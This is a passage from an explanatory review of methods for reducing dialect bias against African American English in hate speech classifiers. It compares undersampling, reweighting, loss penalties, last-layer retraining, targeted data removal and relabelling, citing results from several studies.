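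Nonlinear models could still detect the tube with either version. Their accuracy on the diagnosis fell only slightly, from 0.918 to 0.897 with LEACE and 0.903 with the new version. Linear erasure therefore severely reduced accuracy mainly for linear classifiers, which are also the only classifiers it prevents from detecting the tube.

In a second test, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the new version helped mainly when the two attributes in a pair were strongly associated. Across all pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

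The method of He and colleagues needs enough examples of every combination of group and label, and they did not test it on text. In the X-ray data, they had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions, so the erasure worked less well on new images. The corresponding scarce combination in the Founta data is neutral AAE, with 551 tweets.

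## What is lost when majority examples are discarded?

Undersampling usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but often much less than you would expect from the number of deleted examples. On some benchmarks, a classifier trained on 5% of the data or less did as well for its worst-served group as one trained on all of it. The loss becomes serious when too few examples of each label remain for the classifier to learn the task.

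Deleting majority examples reduces one kind of error and increases another. Suppose a word is abusive in 20% of its uses in AAE and 60% of its uses in WAE, and that 100 AAE tweets and 900 WAE tweets in the training set contain it. A classifier that ignores dialect learns an overall rate of about 56%, which is 36 points too high for AAE. If a researcher cuts the WAE tweets to 100, the expected rate falls to 40%, which is 20 points too high for AAE but now 20 points too low for WAE. Statisticians call this kind of systematic error "bias".

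The new estimate also rests on 200 tweets instead of 1,000. Chance will typically move it by about 3 points, compared with 1.5 before. This sensitivity to the particular examples in the training set is variance, and the two combine as

Expected squared error = bias² + variance

For AAE, the reduction in bias here easily outweighs the increase in variance. With only 10 tweets left per dialect, chance would typically move the estimate by 10 points.

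### The cost in the biography data

Han and colleagues measured this trade-off on the online biographies described earlier, where a classifier predicts a person's occupation. They tried each kind of balance twice, once by deleting examples and once by reweighting them. The gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier correctly predicts the occupation of men and of women in the same job.

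| Kind of balance | Method | Biographies used | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Group | Undersampling | 237,000 | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Group | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Within-class | Undersampling | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Within-class | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Joint | Undersampling | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |
| Joint | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |

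Group balance changed almost nothing because the smaller gender already made up about 46% of the biographies. This result therefore cannot show what group balance does when one group is scarce.

Within-class undersampling deleted 86% of the biographies but reduced accuracy by only 2.9 points, and the gap fell by more than a third. Joint undersampling reduced accuracy by 16.2 points and left a slightly larger gap. With only 88 biographies left in each combination, the classifier had very little data for learning 28 occupations.

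Only part of the 16.2-point loss comes from deleting data. Joint balance makes rare occupations count as much as common ones in training, but the test set keeps their natural frequencies. Joint reweighting has the same aim and deletes nothing, yet it lost 7.6 points. The other 8.6 points are a rough estimate of the loss from discarding data. Discarding data also left the gap 3.5 points wider than reweighting did.

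The within-class results are harder to explain. Reweighting used seven times as much data as undersampling and had the same objective, yet it did worse on both measures. This may be partly because of how Han and colleagues chose their settings. They took the fairest model whose validation accuracy stayed above a floor, which they give as 73.7% for reweighting on the biographies, so they may have passed over more accurate reweighting models. They also chose a learning rate for reweighting that was about 33 times lower than for undersampling.

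On the Moji tweets, however, undersampling left accuracy at 71.9%, about the same as with no balancing, while reweighting raised it to 74.0%. Deleting 60% of the tweets halved the training time.

### When discarding is the best possible method

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, no method that keeps all the data can reliably beat undersampling by more than a constant factor.

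In this setting, the training set has n_maj examples from a majority group and n_min from a minority group, while test examples are equally likely to come from either group. Each example has one of two labels and a single feature x, a number between 0 and 1. The method may assume only that the relevant probabilities change gradually with x. Excess error is how much more often a classifier errs than the best possible classifier would. The theorems are about the minimax excess error, which is the excess error of the best method on the data that is hardest for it.

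The result for label shift covers cases where one label is rarer than the other, such as hateful tweets among normal ones. For any method, the worst-case excess error is at least

1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

The number of majority examples does not appear. To classify a text x, a method has to judge which label is more likely at x. Even if it knew everything about normal tweets, it would still be uncertain how common hateful ones are at x.

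The result for group shift is closer to the dialect problem. The groups now differ in which values of x are common, but a given x has the same chance of each label in both. Here the bound depends on the overlap, τ, which is 1 minus the total variation distance described earlier, so identical groups have an overlap of 1. The worst-case excess error is at least

1 / (200 · [(2 − τ) · n_min + τ · n_maj]^(1/3))

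With no overlap, the majority examples again drop out of the formula, because they provide correct labels only for values of x that never occur in the minority group. They begin to contribute as the overlap τ rises, and their contribution is substantial once τ is well above n_min / n_maj.

Chatterji and colleagues then showed that a very simple method reaches the same rate:

1. Undersample the majority group to the size of the minority group.
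2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, with the number of bins proportional to n_min^(1/3).
3. In each bin, predict whichever label is more common among the remaining examples.

The undersampled binning estimator has an excess error of at most C / n_min^(1/3), where C is a constant and n_min is the number of minority examples. Under label shift, or under group shift with little overlap, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

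The cube root comes from the choice of bin width. With K bins, the true probability of a label can vary by up to 1/K inside a bin, so wide bins cause bias. Each bin holds roughly n/K examples, so chance moves its observed label share by about √(K/n), and narrow bins cause variance. The two errors are equal when K = n^(1/3), and each is then n^(−1/3). Halving the worst-case excess error therefore takes eight times as many minority examples.

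These formulas are useful for seeing how the error scales, but not for estimating its size. With 1,000 minority examples, the label shift bound is 1/6,000, or less than 0.02 percentage points, which is too small for any developer to notice.

Chatterji and colleagues also tested the prediction on photographs of cats and dogs. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and trained neural networks with a loss that gave the dogs more weight. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6%. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original 5 to 1 ratio was less than 2% better than adding only dogs.

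### Do the conditions hold for dialects?

The overlap in the theorem is between whole inputs, not words. Researchers usually assign dialect from the text of the tweet, so the same text cannot belong to both groups, and the overlap is zero even though AAE and WAE share most of their vocabulary. Under the theorem, then, that shared vocabulary does not imply a real loss when WAE tweets are deleted.

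However, a classifier that learns from WAE tweets that a particular threat is abusive can recognise the same threat in an AAE tweet. In the theorem's setting, a method cannot assume this extra structure. Chatterji and colleagues say that a method has to use such structure to outperform undersampling, and shared vocabulary is an obvious candidate.

Overlap can also be estimated inside a model's representation. With equal groups, the best possible accuracy at identifying a text's group is 1 − τ/2. A classifier could identify dialect from DeepMoji's output 92% of the time, so the overlap there is at most about 16%. In the Founta data, n_min / n_maj is about 10%, so the WAE tweets would be of some use at that overlap. With the Founta counts in the group shift formula, an overlap of 16% lowers the bound by 17% compared with no overlap, and an overlap of 50% lowers it by a third. These figures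 are only a rough guide, because they combine an encoder tested on one dataset with counts from another.

Evidence from online comments suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs to know about one group from examples outside it. The groups in this evidence are defined by what comments mention, which is different from the dialect they are written in. Alloula and colleagues varied the share of training comments that mention race. As a group's share rose from none to all, accuracy at detecting toxicity in comments from that group rose by about 3.7 points on average. For mentions of sexual orientation, the increase was 9.4 points. Both effects almost disappeared when they retrained only the last layer.

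Another assumption is that a given input has the same chance of being abusive in both groups. This fails if a word is friendly in one dialect but insulting in the other, and the classifier cannot detect which dialect the input is in. Majority examples can then mislead the classifier, which strengthens the case for discarding some of them.

The bin calculation used only one feature, and the error shrinks more slowly when there are more. With d features, the error is n^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples with two features and 2^2,306 times as many with DeepMoji's 2,304. Real classifiers learn from far fewer tweets because language is much more regular than the worst case.

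The theorems concern total error on a test set with equally sized groups, and that error can be low even when the false positive rate on AAE is high. The group shift theorem also applies to balancing only the groups, whereas the experiments below balance every combination of group and label.

### Undersampling compared with reweighting

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on four standard datasets. In each one, some attribute is a misleading clue to the label:

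- CelebA has photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men.
- Waterbirds has pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match.
- CivilComments has online comments labelled toxic or not. Comments that mention an identity group are toxic about twice as often as others.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences. The task is to decide how they are related, and words such as "no" and "never" make a contradiction more likely.

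Worst-group accuracy, shown in the table in percent, is the accuracy on the combination of attribute and label that the classifier predicts least accurately. The share of data kept is calculated from the paper's group counts. Group DRO is a more complex method that keeps all the data and gives more weight to the groups with the highest current error.

| Dataset | Data kept by undersampling | No balancing | Undersampling | Reweighting | Group DRO |
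|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 4% | 67.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |

Undersampling and reweighting scored within two points of each other on every dataset. On CivilComments, the dataset closest to hate speech detection, undersampling improved the worst group's score by more than ten points.

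On MultiNLI, undersampling was nine points behind group DRO. The discarded data probably explains little of this gap, because reweighting kept all the data and did almost as badly. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that fully balancing the groups, by either method, is too strong a correction for this dataset. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words that act as the misleading clue, and removing that clue completely restricts what the model can learn from the other pairs. Group DRO can make a milder correction.

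On CivilComments, discarding examples to make the toxic and non-toxic classes equal in size, without regard to identity mentions, reduced worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 51.2%. Random deletion can also remove most of a group that is already scarce. In the Founta data, cutting every class to the size of the hateful one would leave only about 44 of the 551 neutral AAE tweets.

Undersampling had a much larger advantage in an earlier comparison. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* also used the CelebA hair task, with neural networks of different sizes. With reweighting, the smallest network had the lowest error on the worst group, at 25.6%, while networks large enough to classify every training example correctly had worst-group errors above 60%. When the training data was undersampled to 3.4% of its original size, a large network's worst-group error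 was only 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

The paper's explanation is that a large network can memorise individual examples. If nearly all the blond people in the training set are women, the network can use gender as a shortcut and memorise the few blond men. It then makes no errors in training, so giving those men extra weight has little effect. In the simplified linear model the paper analyses, reweighting does not change the final classifier. Undersampling does change it, because it removes most of the examples for which the shortcut works. To keep using the shortcut, the network would have to memorise so large a share of the remaining examples that learning to recognise hair colour becomes easier.

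*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises a related reason from Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023), which concerns classifiers that separate two labels by the widest possible gap. The boundary of such a classifier depends on the most extreme examples. A larger group usually contains more of these, so it can push the boundary towards the smaller group. Making the groups equal in size reduces this effect.

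The two sets of results probably differ because the researchers trained their models differently. Idrissi and colleagues started from a pretrained network, tuned its regularisation and stopped training at the best point. Their reweighted model had an error of 15.7% on the worst CelebA group, close to the 14.4% for undersampling. When they removed early stopping and weakened the regularisation, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 with undersampling.

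Stopping early also makes reweighting resemble undersampling. Idrissi and colleagues reweighted by drawing rare examples more often, so a short training run skips many of the common ones. They calculate that their best reweighted CelebA model saw only 44% of the majority examples. They recommend trying undersampling first because it is faster and depends less on tuning. But all the methods, including undersampling, needed validation data with group labels to choose the best model.

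Reweighting avoids deleting data, but it can still harm a group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 accurately labelled datasets for each of several conditions. In one condition, a group made up 20% of the data and had the outcome more often than everyone else (13.5% compared with 10%). Reweighting to remove the link between group and outcome raised that group's share of missed cases by 6 points. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from this increase, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

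In the Founta data, AAE is also the smaller group with the higher labelled rate of abuse. If those labels were correct, removing the skew could make a classifier miss more abusive AAE tweets. These extra misses would come from changing the label mix, so undersampling to the same mix could cause them too.

### Discarding less

Classes can be balanced without discarding all the surplus majority examples. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) tested a mixture that deletes only some of the larger class, then samples the smaller class more often to make up the difference. For balancing classes, this beat both full undersampling and upsampling alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it did not beat undersampling, but it avoided most of the collapse in worst-group accuracy that upsampling caused.

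Allowing some imbalance can save many examples. Joint balance keeps about 3,300 of the Founta tweets, while letting each combination of dialect and label be up to twice the size of the smallest would keep about 5,700. Some label skew would return, with neutral tweets making up 23% of the AAE examples and 33% of the WAE ones.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, question whether exact balance is the right target. They calculated the accuracy a simple linear classifier would reach on a balanced test set after training on many different mixes of four groups. A fully balanced mix gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%, including some far from balanced. Results were similar when they trained neural networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets, one of them drawn from CivilComments.

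They also worked out which change in the mix should improve accuracy fastest, given how easily a model can detect the label and the misleading attribute. In one test on artificial bird pictures, undersampling to a mix chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 83.7% for full balance. Average accuracy reportedly rose from 77.7% to 90.1%, but the 77.7% must be wrong or measure something else, because an average over the groups cannot be lower than the accuracy of the worst one.

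Pan and colleagues' evidence that exact balance is unnecessary is therefore stronger than their evidence that their alternative is much more accurate. The finding about balance fits the earlier Moji experiment, in which undersampling to a 40% mix left a smaller gap between dialects than undersampling to 50%.

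## Can the imbalance be corrected without discarding data?

Several methods keep all or most of the training data and still narrow the gaps between groups. However, most of them learn from the same few harmless AAE tweets that limit undersampling, and on hate speech data the measured reductions in false positives often come down to a few tweets. The methods also differ in what they need to know about dialect:

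| Method | Dialect known during training | Dialect known for new posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | For every training tweet | No |
| Penalty on loss differences | For every training tweet | No |
| Last-layer retraining | For a small balanced set | No |
| Targeted removal | For a validation set | No |
| AAE-specialised ensemble | For every training tweet | Yes |
| Dialect as an auxiliary task | For every training tweet | No |

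### Reweighting

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. For joint balance, the weight is inversely proportional to the number of examples with the same dialect and label. In the Founta counts, each of the 551 neutral AAE tweets would count 63 times as much as each of the 34,881 neutral WAE tweets. On Moji, Han and colleagues found that reweighting and one kind of loss penalty were the most accurate methods when there were unequal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

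As in the CelebA experiments, these weights can lose their effect once a large network classifies every training example correctly. Let m be the log odds that the network gives to a tweet's correct label. Once m is large, the usual loss is about e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 63 therefore has the same effect as lowering m by ln 63, or about 4.1. This shift matters early in training, when m is near zero. But the network can keep reducing its loss by making all its scores larger, and once typical scores reach 40 or 400, a shift of 4 makes little difference. For linear networks, the boundary between the labels ends up where the gap is widest, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this process.

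Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to how many test images the networks classified as dogs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that the effect of the weights fades on pictures of cats and dogs.

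The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, but with the more extreme weights this took over 100 passes through the data. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights should still influence a hate speech classifier trained in the usual way. In the image experiments, penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by label rather than dialect, but the argument about scores applies to any weighting.

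### Penalising differences in loss

Another option is to add the disparity itself to the training objective. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, minimise

Loss = L + λ · Σ |L(y,z) − L(y)|

Here L is the average loss over all examples, L(y) the average over those with label y, and L(y,z) the average over those with label y and dialect z. The sum covers every combination of label and dialect. Similar losses usually mean similar rates of correct classification, so the penalty approximates equal opportunity for every label.

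With two dialects, this amounts to reweighting that adjusts itself during training. If the classifier does worse on harmless AAE tweets than on harmless WAE ones, the weight of the AAE combination rises from n(y,z)/n to n(y,z)/n + λ, and the weight of the WAE combination falls by λ. The adjustment reverses if the classifier starts doing better on the AAE tweets. When λ is larger than a combination's share of the data, its weight can become negative, and training then pushes the classifier to do worse on the better-served dialect.

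Shen and colleagues tested the full penalty and two partial versions, one that only raises weights and one that only lowers them. They ran each ten times on Moji and on the online biographies, with the encoder frozen. Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Biographies accuracy | Biographies gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
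| Reweighting | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 8.6 |
| Full penalty | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
| Raising weights only | 75.9 | 13.8 | 80.0 | 9.0 |
| Lowering weights only | 75.3 | 14.5 | 76.7 | 19.2 |

On Moji, the full penalty left the smallest gap. On the biographies, it preserved accuracy much better than reweighting but removed only about half as much of the gap. Raising some weights without lowering any left a gap close to reweighting's on the biographies, with accuracy nearly four points higher. Lowering the weights of better-served groups was harmful on its own, possibly because it weakens the signal for rare occupations.

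*Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applied a related penalty to hate speech detection, based on the squared difference between the two dialects' losses on the Davidson data. The BERT classifier was initially 88.1% accurate on AAE tweets and 94.3% accurate on other tweets. With all the emphasis on balance, both accuracies were about 91.5%. On the test data, the false positive rate fell from 13.3% to 8.8% for AAE tweets and rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for other tweets.

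Only 302 of the 9,027 AAE tweets in this version of the dataset are labelled harmless, so the test set, a fifth of the data, contains about 60 harmless AAE tweets. The improvement for AAE is therefore roughly three tweets, while the increase for other tweets is about 20.

Equal accuracy is also a doubtful goal when annotators have labelled 97% of the AAE tweets abusive or hateful. False positives can account for less than half a percentage point of the original 12% error rate on AAE, so nearly all the other errors must be tweets that annotators considered abusive and the classifier did not flag. Accuracy on AAE therefore rose mostly because the classifier flagged more AAE tweets, whereas the penalty should reduce flagging if the labels are biased.

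Penalties can also make training unstable. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) tried MinDiff, a penalty meant to equalise false positive rates. On the Founta data, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 82.4%. Over ten runs, the classifier missed an average of 53% of the toxic AAE tweets, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which suggests that it flagged almost nothing in about half the runs. Halevy and colleagues note that the number of examples in each group limits the method.

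### Retraining only the last layer

A balanced set too small to train a whole network may still be large enough to train its last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) sets out the method:

1. Train a network on all the data, without balancing anything.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction.
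3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which the groups are equal in size.

The rationale for retraining only the last layer is that ordinary training already produces useful features alongside the misleading ones, and the last layer determines how much each feature counts. The new layer can be as simple as a logistic regression, as in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023).

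For the Founta data, the small set could be the roughly 3,300 tweets that joint balance keeps. The other 44,000 would still help the network learn to recognize abuse, and only the small set would need dialect labels.

The Moji experiments by Shen and colleagues give a rough idea of what this could achieve for dialect. The researchers trained only two layers on top of a frozen encoder, and undersampling the data for those layers reduced the gap from 40.2 points to 15.0. The comparison is imperfect because their encoder had not been trained on the skewed tweets, whereas the encoder in last-layer retraining would have been.

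Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have dropped. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore select features from all layers and train a new classifier on them. They report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Removing only the most harmful examples

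Undersampling deletes majority examples at random, including some that may do no harm. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) estimates which training examples most harm the model's performance on the groups it serves worst, and deletes only those.

The method relies on a datamodel, a simple formula that predicts how a classifier would perform if it were trained on a different subset of the data. For a validation example v, let τᵢ(v) be the estimated effect of training example i on the log odds that the classifier gives to the correct label of v. The prediction for any subset is the sum of these effects over the examples in it. The estimates come from the classifier's gradients, typically averaged over 100 models that are each trained on half the data. The method then has three steps:

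1. For each group g in the validation set, average the effects of training example i to get τᵢ(g).
2. Combine the averages into a score, Aᵢ = Σ e^ℓ(g) · τᵢ(g) / Σ e^ℓ(g), where ℓ(g) is the current loss on group g. Groups with higher losses count for more.
3. Delete every training example with a negative score and train again.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss is 1.0 on harmless AAE tweets and 0.2 on harmless WAE ones, with no other groups. The AAE group then gets 69% of the weight. A training tweet that lowers the log odds by 0.03 for AAE and raises them by 0.02 for WAE scores about −0.014, so the method deletes it.

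Jain and colleagues tested this on a version of CelebA in which the task is to tell old faces from young ones and gender is the misleading clue. Balancing the data would have meant deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 images. Their method needed to delete only about 10,000. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, on this and three other datasets:

| Dataset | No correction | Undersampling | Reweighting | Last layer only | Targeted removal |
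|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 89.0 | 87.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 76.0 |

Targeted removal beat undersampling on all four by about 2 to 8 points. The improvements over no correction might be smaller in careful practice, because the uncorrected models were weak. Idrissi and colleagues' uncorrected models scored about 30 points higher on blond hair and Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining also had an advantage on Waterbirds because it learns from the validation set, which has 133 examples of the worst group, while the training set has only 56.

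Many of the images with the most negative scores were mislabelled, such as those of people with platinum blond hair labelled as having grey hair. None of these datasets involves dialect, but on tweets the method might similarly find harmless AAE that annotators had marked as abusive. This would require trustworthy validation labels, because if they had the same bias, the method could instead delete the correctly labelled tweets that contradict them.

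### A separate classifier for AAE

The remaining methods give the model more information about dialect. Halevy and colleagues built an ensemble that gives AAE tweets a second hearing:

1. A general BERT classifier checks every tweet and lets through those it considers non-toxic.
2. If it flags a tweet, the Blodgett model estimates the dialect.
3. If the AAE probability is at least 60%, a specialised classifier makes the final decision. Otherwise the flag stands.

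To build the specialised classifier, they trained BERT to fill in missing words in unlabelled AAE tweets from the Blodgett collection, then fine-tuned it on the AAE tweets in the toxicity dataset. The arrangement can only remove flags from tweets identified as AAE, so it cannot achieve fairness by flagging more WAE tweets.

On the Founta data, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, while overall accuracy stayed at 94.3%. On the Davidson data, the false positive rate fell from 30.8% to 26.2%. But the two test sets contain only about 17 and 13 harmless AAE tweets, respectively, so each improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run on average. The specialised classifier also learned from the same annotators' labels, and they had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets "toxic".

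Halevy and colleagues examined 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble had misclassified in one run and judged that the annotators had mislabelled six of them. The ensemble had classified five of those six as non-toxic, which suggests that it had unlearned some of the annotators' bias. Three of the other errors were toxic tweets that the Blodgett model had wrongly classified as AAE and the ensemble had classified as non-toxic. Halevy and colleagues thought two of these were toxic towards Black people.

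If a platform uses dialect in live moderation, a mistake by the dialect model can cancel a correct flag. The platform also has to infer the dialect of every post it is about to remove.

### Dialect as an auxiliary task

Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, use dialect only during training. Their model has one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each task, and training alternates between recognising offensive posts and recognising AAE. This deliberately teaches the encoder about dialect, whereas adversarial debiasing tries to remove that information. The researchers hope that a model that can recognise a feature of AAE will be less likely to mistake it for a sign of abuse.

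They used about 45,000 posts from online communities, with labels for five things, including whether a post is offensive, whether the offence is intentional and whether the post is lewd. The posts had no dialect labels, so they trained a classifier on the Blodgett tweets to supply them. (For that classifier, discarding nearly 57 million non-AAE tweets worked almost as well as weighting them.) These are the false positive rates for offensiveness, averaged over five runs:

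| Tasks learned together | AAE | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| All five labels | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| All five labels and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% |

Adding dialect to a single task cut the rate at which harmless AAE posts were wrongly flagged by 1.8 points. Learning the five labels together cut it by 4.1 points, but adding dialect to those five undid about half of that reduction. Information about intent and lewdness was therefore more useful than information about dialect. Even the best version wrongly flagged harmless AAE posts almost twice as often as other harmless posts.

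### Rewriting standard English as AAE

Spliethöver and colleagues suggest automatic dialect translation as a next step. They cite Ziems and colleagues (2022), who used rules to turn an existing language benchmark into a dialect version. Rules can reproduce features such as the habitual "be" or a dropped "is". If a developer translates every harmless WAE tweet and keeps its label, the training set gains as many harmless AAE examples as it had harmless WAE ones. The same can be done for abusive tweets.

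AAE speakers' tweets differ from standard English tweets in topics, spelling, slang and jokes as well as grammar, and grammatical rules leave out these other differences. A classifier might learn that "he be working" is harmless and still flag a friendly use of the n-word. Language models can imitate more of the vocabulary, but they may exaggerate the dialect or use its features where speakers wouldn't.

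The correct label can also change in translation. A word that is insulting in a WAE tweet may be friendly in an AAE one, so copying the label could introduce the error the method is meant to remove. People who know the dialect would therefore need to check the generated examples, and a developer should measure the result on tweets that AAE speakers actually wrote.

### When both groups and labels are skewed

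Most of these methods require the developer to choose how much to correct. Yalcin and colleagues studied that choice in bank fraud data where 4.3% of customers are aged 50 or over and 1.1% of records are fraudulent. They tested four ordinary classifiers and a method that learns a fairer representation of the data. When they balanced the age groups within each label but left fraud at 1.1%, four of the five detected no fraud. Balancing the fraud labels allowed all five to detect some.

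However, after the labels were balanced, the ordinary classifiers reportedly had an accuracy of 75% to 80%, and about three-quarters of their fraud alerts were correct. This combination is impossible on test data with 1.1% fraud, so the figures probably come from balanced test data.

Yalcin and colleagues then searched for the best partial balance. They adjusted the share of each age group, the share of fraud, and the difference in fraud rates between the age groups, each on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully balanced). They scored each combination on fairness and detection together. Even within one dataset, the best balance depended on the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did best with the fraud labels fully balanced and the age shares barely changed. Logistic regression did best with the share of fraud unchanged and the age groups moved about halfway to equality.

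During the search, the chosen classifiers flagged both age groups at almost the same rate, but each test set had only 1,000 records, about 43 of them from older customers. On 100,000 records, the four ordinary classifiers flagged older customers only 51% to 58% as often as younger ones. The rates stayed closer to equal on vehicle insurance claims, where fraud is more common (6%). There, the classifiers flagged one sex 88% to 100% as often as the other, although the classifier with the most equal rates was only 12% accurate.

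A developer who tuned the balance of dialects on a few dozen harmless AAE tweets could make the same mistake.

### Collecting more harmless AAE

Combining existing datasets does not solve the shortage. Halevy and colleagues merged tweets from four datasets into a set of 134,457. It had 6,205 AAE tweets, but 94% were labelled toxic, leaving about 370 that were not. BERT's false positive rate for AAE was 30.0% on the merged data, compared with 22.9% on the Founta data alone. They conclude that correcting the models is not enough and call for relabelling or a new dataset with less bias against AAE.

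In the Founta data, a developer would have to add about 14,400 neutral AAE tweets to the existing 551 to give AAE the same share of neutral tweets as WAE without deleting anything. AAE would then make up 30% of the training set instead of 9%. Fewer new tweets would be needed if some of the AAE tweets now marked offensive are harmless.

Testing needs more examples too. Measuring a false positive rate of 20% to within three percentage points takes nearly 700 harmless AAE tweets, more than the whole Founta dataset contains. Halevy and colleagues' test set has 17, which gives a margin of about 19 points.

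There is plenty of unlabelled AAE text, since the Blodgett collection has more than a million tweets from users with high AAE scores. Most tweets in a random sample would probably be harmless, because abuse is rare on Twitter. But if all the new AAE tweets came from one year or one set of users, a classifier could learn to recognise the source rather than that AAE is usually harmless. The new data should therefore include WAE tweets collected in the same way, as well as some abusive AAE tweets so that the classifier can still recognise abuse in the dialect.

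Labelling is the expensive part, and AAE speakers would do much of it. They are best placed to judge whether a phrase is friendly, rude or threatening, but they would have to read a good deal of abuse, some of it aimed at them. They also disagree with each other, so each tweet would need several annotators. Reasonable conditions would include fair pay for annotators, a say in the labelling rules, and consent from the people whose casual posts go into the dataset. Those people have reason to be cautious, because the same data could help a platform or a government identify AAE speakers.

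## Can balanced data make up for biased labels?

Balancing usually can't make up for biased labels, because it changes which tweets are in the training set but doesn't correct their labels. In theory, a fairness constraint can still lead to the right classifier, but only under strong assumptions, mainly that annotators make their mistakes at random. In a direct comparison on hate speech data, correcting labels worked better than debiasing without correcting them.

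Suppose a dataset has 1,000 AAE tweets and 9,000 WAE tweets, and 80% of the tweets in each dialect are harmless. Annotators label every WAE tweet correctly but mark a quarter of the harmless AAE tweets as abusive. The table shows this invented dataset before and after three kinds of balancing:

| Training set | AAE labelled harmless | AAE labelled abusive (actually harmless) | WAE labelled harmless / abusive | Harmless AAE mislabelled |
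|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 400 (200) | 7,200 / 1,800 | 25% |
| Equal group sizes | 600 | 400 (200) | 800 / 200 | 25% |
| Equal label mixes, deleting WAE | 600 | 400 (200) | 600 / 400 | 25% |
| Equal label mixes, deleting AAE | 600 | 150 (75) | 7,200 / 1,800 | 11% |

Changing the group sizes doesn't change the 25%. Deleting WAE tweets leaves the AAE labels as they were, and deleting AAE tweets at random removes right and wrong labels in proportion. In the third row, the label skew is gone but all 200 mislabelled tweets remain, so a developer who checked only the label mixes would find nothing wrong. In the last row, the share falls because the deletion removed 125 mislabelled tweets, but it also removed 125 truly abusive ones, so half of the remaining AAE tweets labelled abusive are still harmless.

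The effect of labeling mistakes depends on how they are distributed. If annotators spread them evenly, three-quarters of the examples of any harmless AAE phrase have the right label, and a classifier that follows the majority will learn correctly. But if annotators mark one friendly greeting abusive 60% of the time, the classifier learns that the greeting is abusive. Adding any number of WAE tweets that don't contain the greeting won't correct this.

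### What changes when annotators know the dialect

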